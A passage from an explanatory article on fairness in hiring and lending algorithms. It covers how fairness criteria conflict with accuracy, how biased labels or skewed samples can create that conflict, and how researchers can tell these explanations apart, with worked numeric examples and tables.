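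With several skills, the employer has more to adjust. In a small example that fits their assumptions, four traits contribute equally to a worker's productivity and vary equally and independently within each group. Workers can train the first two, and the other two are fixed. The groups start out identical, but the same amount of training costs group B twice as much. Workers train each skill in proportion to its weight in the hiring score divided by their training cost.

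| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | 1 | 2 |
| Traits in the hiring score | Skill 1 and fixed trait 3 | Skills 1 and 2 |
| Training in skills 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Total gain in productivity | 1 | 1 |
| Average gain in hiring score | 1 | 1 |

Productivity rises equally in both groups, and so do scores. Each score is the sum of two of the four traits, so it is equally informative in both groups. A single cut-off then gives equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal success rates among the people hired, although the score is far from perfect.

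This resolves the conflict between the fairness criteria, but independence still makes the score less accurate here, because a score that counted all four traits would predict productivity better. If the employer used that score for everyone, group A would train by 2 units in total and group B by 1, and the gap would reopen. The employer also has to judge the groups by different traits. Someone in A who is strong in skill 2 might reasonably call this unfair, and discrimination law might forbid it.

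Somerstep and colleagues prove that suitable policies exist under these assumptions:

- Traits follow bell curves, and the cost of training rises with the square of the amount.
- A separate activity improves each trainable skill, and some traits are fixed.
- People with the same traits are equally productive in both groups.
- The groups differ either in their starting skills or in their training costs, but not both.

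They expect the result to hold more widely. In a simulation where the groups differed in both ways, their method came close to satisfying all the criteria, though not perfectly on workers outside its training data. The most demanding requirement is that the employer know how people will respond to its policy, as in Rateike and colleagues' work. Because the employer chooses the policy for its long-run effect, the result doesn't support the claim that imposing equal selection rates alone will make the groups converge.

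### Was the conflict ever real?

Other researchers argue that the conflict between fairness and accuracy can be false from the start, because the labels used to measure accuracy are biased. This kind of conflict can disappear without anyone changing their behaviour.

Suppose 60 of 100 people in each group would repay, but 20 of the 60 in group B would pay a few weeks late. The lender records late payers as defaulters in group B but not in group A. The lender can also tell from the features who is likely to pay late.

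| Policy | Selection rates, A and B | Errors in B by the records | Real errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the records | 60%, 40% | 0 | 20 |
| Equal rates, adding the 20 late payers | 60%, 60% | 20 | 0 |
| Equal rates, adding 20 refused people at random | 60%, 60% | 20 | about 27 |

Equal selection rates lower accuracy in group B by 20 points when measured against the records. In reality, they can remove every error, but only if the lender picks the right people. Picking at random makes the decisions worse than before.

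Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea with simulated data, because real datasets rarely include unbiased labels. They generated fair labels, corrupted them, and trained classifiers on the corrupted ones with penalties for unequal selection rates. Fairer classifiers were less accurate against the corrupted labels but more accurate against the fair ones. But the simulation assumes that the true labels are independent of group, and Wick and colleagues say their conclusions don't apply where that assumption is false.

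*ABCFair* (2024) reports the same reversal on a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. As fairness methods trained on the biased labels became fairer, they became less accurate when tested on those labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. Methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is better evidence than a simulation, although it comes from one dataset.

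Dutta and colleagues also attribute the trade-off to biased data, but they mean biased features. They prove that for any classifier that satisfies equality of opportunity but loses some accuracy on the given data, there are "ideal" data on which the same kind of classifier is both fair and as accurate as possible. In the exam example, the ideal data lower the average score of unqualified people in group B from 1 to 0, so that B's scores look like A's. Such data always exist mathematically, so their existence is not evidence that they describe the real applicants.

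Even if the true gap is zero, requiring equal selection rates corrects only some kinds of bias. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) shows that this requirement can bring a model closer to the truth when labels are wrong but the sample is representative, and can move it further away when the sample itself is skewed. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups, A and B, have strong features and a 90% chance of succeeding, while the rest have weak features and a 10% chance. If four-fifths of B's successes are missing from the data, only 23% of the remaining people in B have strong features. A model that correctly accepts everyone with strong features, and no one else, then selects 50% of A and 23% of B in the sample. Forcing these rates to be equal would make it accept people in B who have only a 10% chance of succeeding.

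Wick and colleagues avoided this problem by equalising selection rates on a representative set of unlabelled data. A lender can do something similar, since it has the features of everyone who applies. It should compare selection rates among all applicants, not just among the past borrowers whose outcomes it knows.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can separate biased labels from real change by measuring the same outcome accurately on two dates. Suppose the recorded gap is 20 points before a lender adopts equal selection rates and 8 points five years later. If the true gap was 8 points on both dates, the lender has only corrected its records. If it fell from 20 to 8, people's outcomes have changed. Both can happen together. If the true gap fell from 14 to 8, then 6 of the original 20 points were an error in the records and another 6 later closed.

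If biased labels fully explain the loss of accuracy from enforcing independence, the loss should disappear as soon as someone scores the original predictions against better labels, even before the lender deploys anything. If the loss remains with accurate labels and equal base rates, the features are likely less informative about the disadvantaged group, and better features for that group should reduce the loss.

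Favier and colleagues offer a partial test for lenders that have only the biased records. Random labelling errors make people's outcomes look less predictable. In one of their invented datasets, 71% of men have a good outcome, including every man with a doctorate and no man whose highest degree is a bachelor's. Random errors in the men's labels would have blurred this pattern, so 71% must be the true rate. Among women the recorded rate is 27%, and only two-thirds of those with doctorates have a good outcome recorded. At most a third of women's good outcomes could therefore have been mislabelled as bad, which puts their true rate at 41% or less, so random mislabelling cannot explain the whole gap between men and women.

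In another of their datasets, the true rate could lie between 33% and 83% for men and between 17% and 67% for women. The ranges overlap, so the groups might be equal, but the test doesn't show that they are. It also can't rule out a skewed sample, because any dataset could have come from an equal population through some form of selection.

The test also assumes that errors in the labels depend only on a person's group and true outcome. In the late-payment example, the errors depend on features that the lender can see. The records look perfectly predictable in both groups, and the test would put the true base rates at 60% and 40%, although both are 60%. To find the mistake, someone would have to check whether the people recorded as defaulters had eventually paid.
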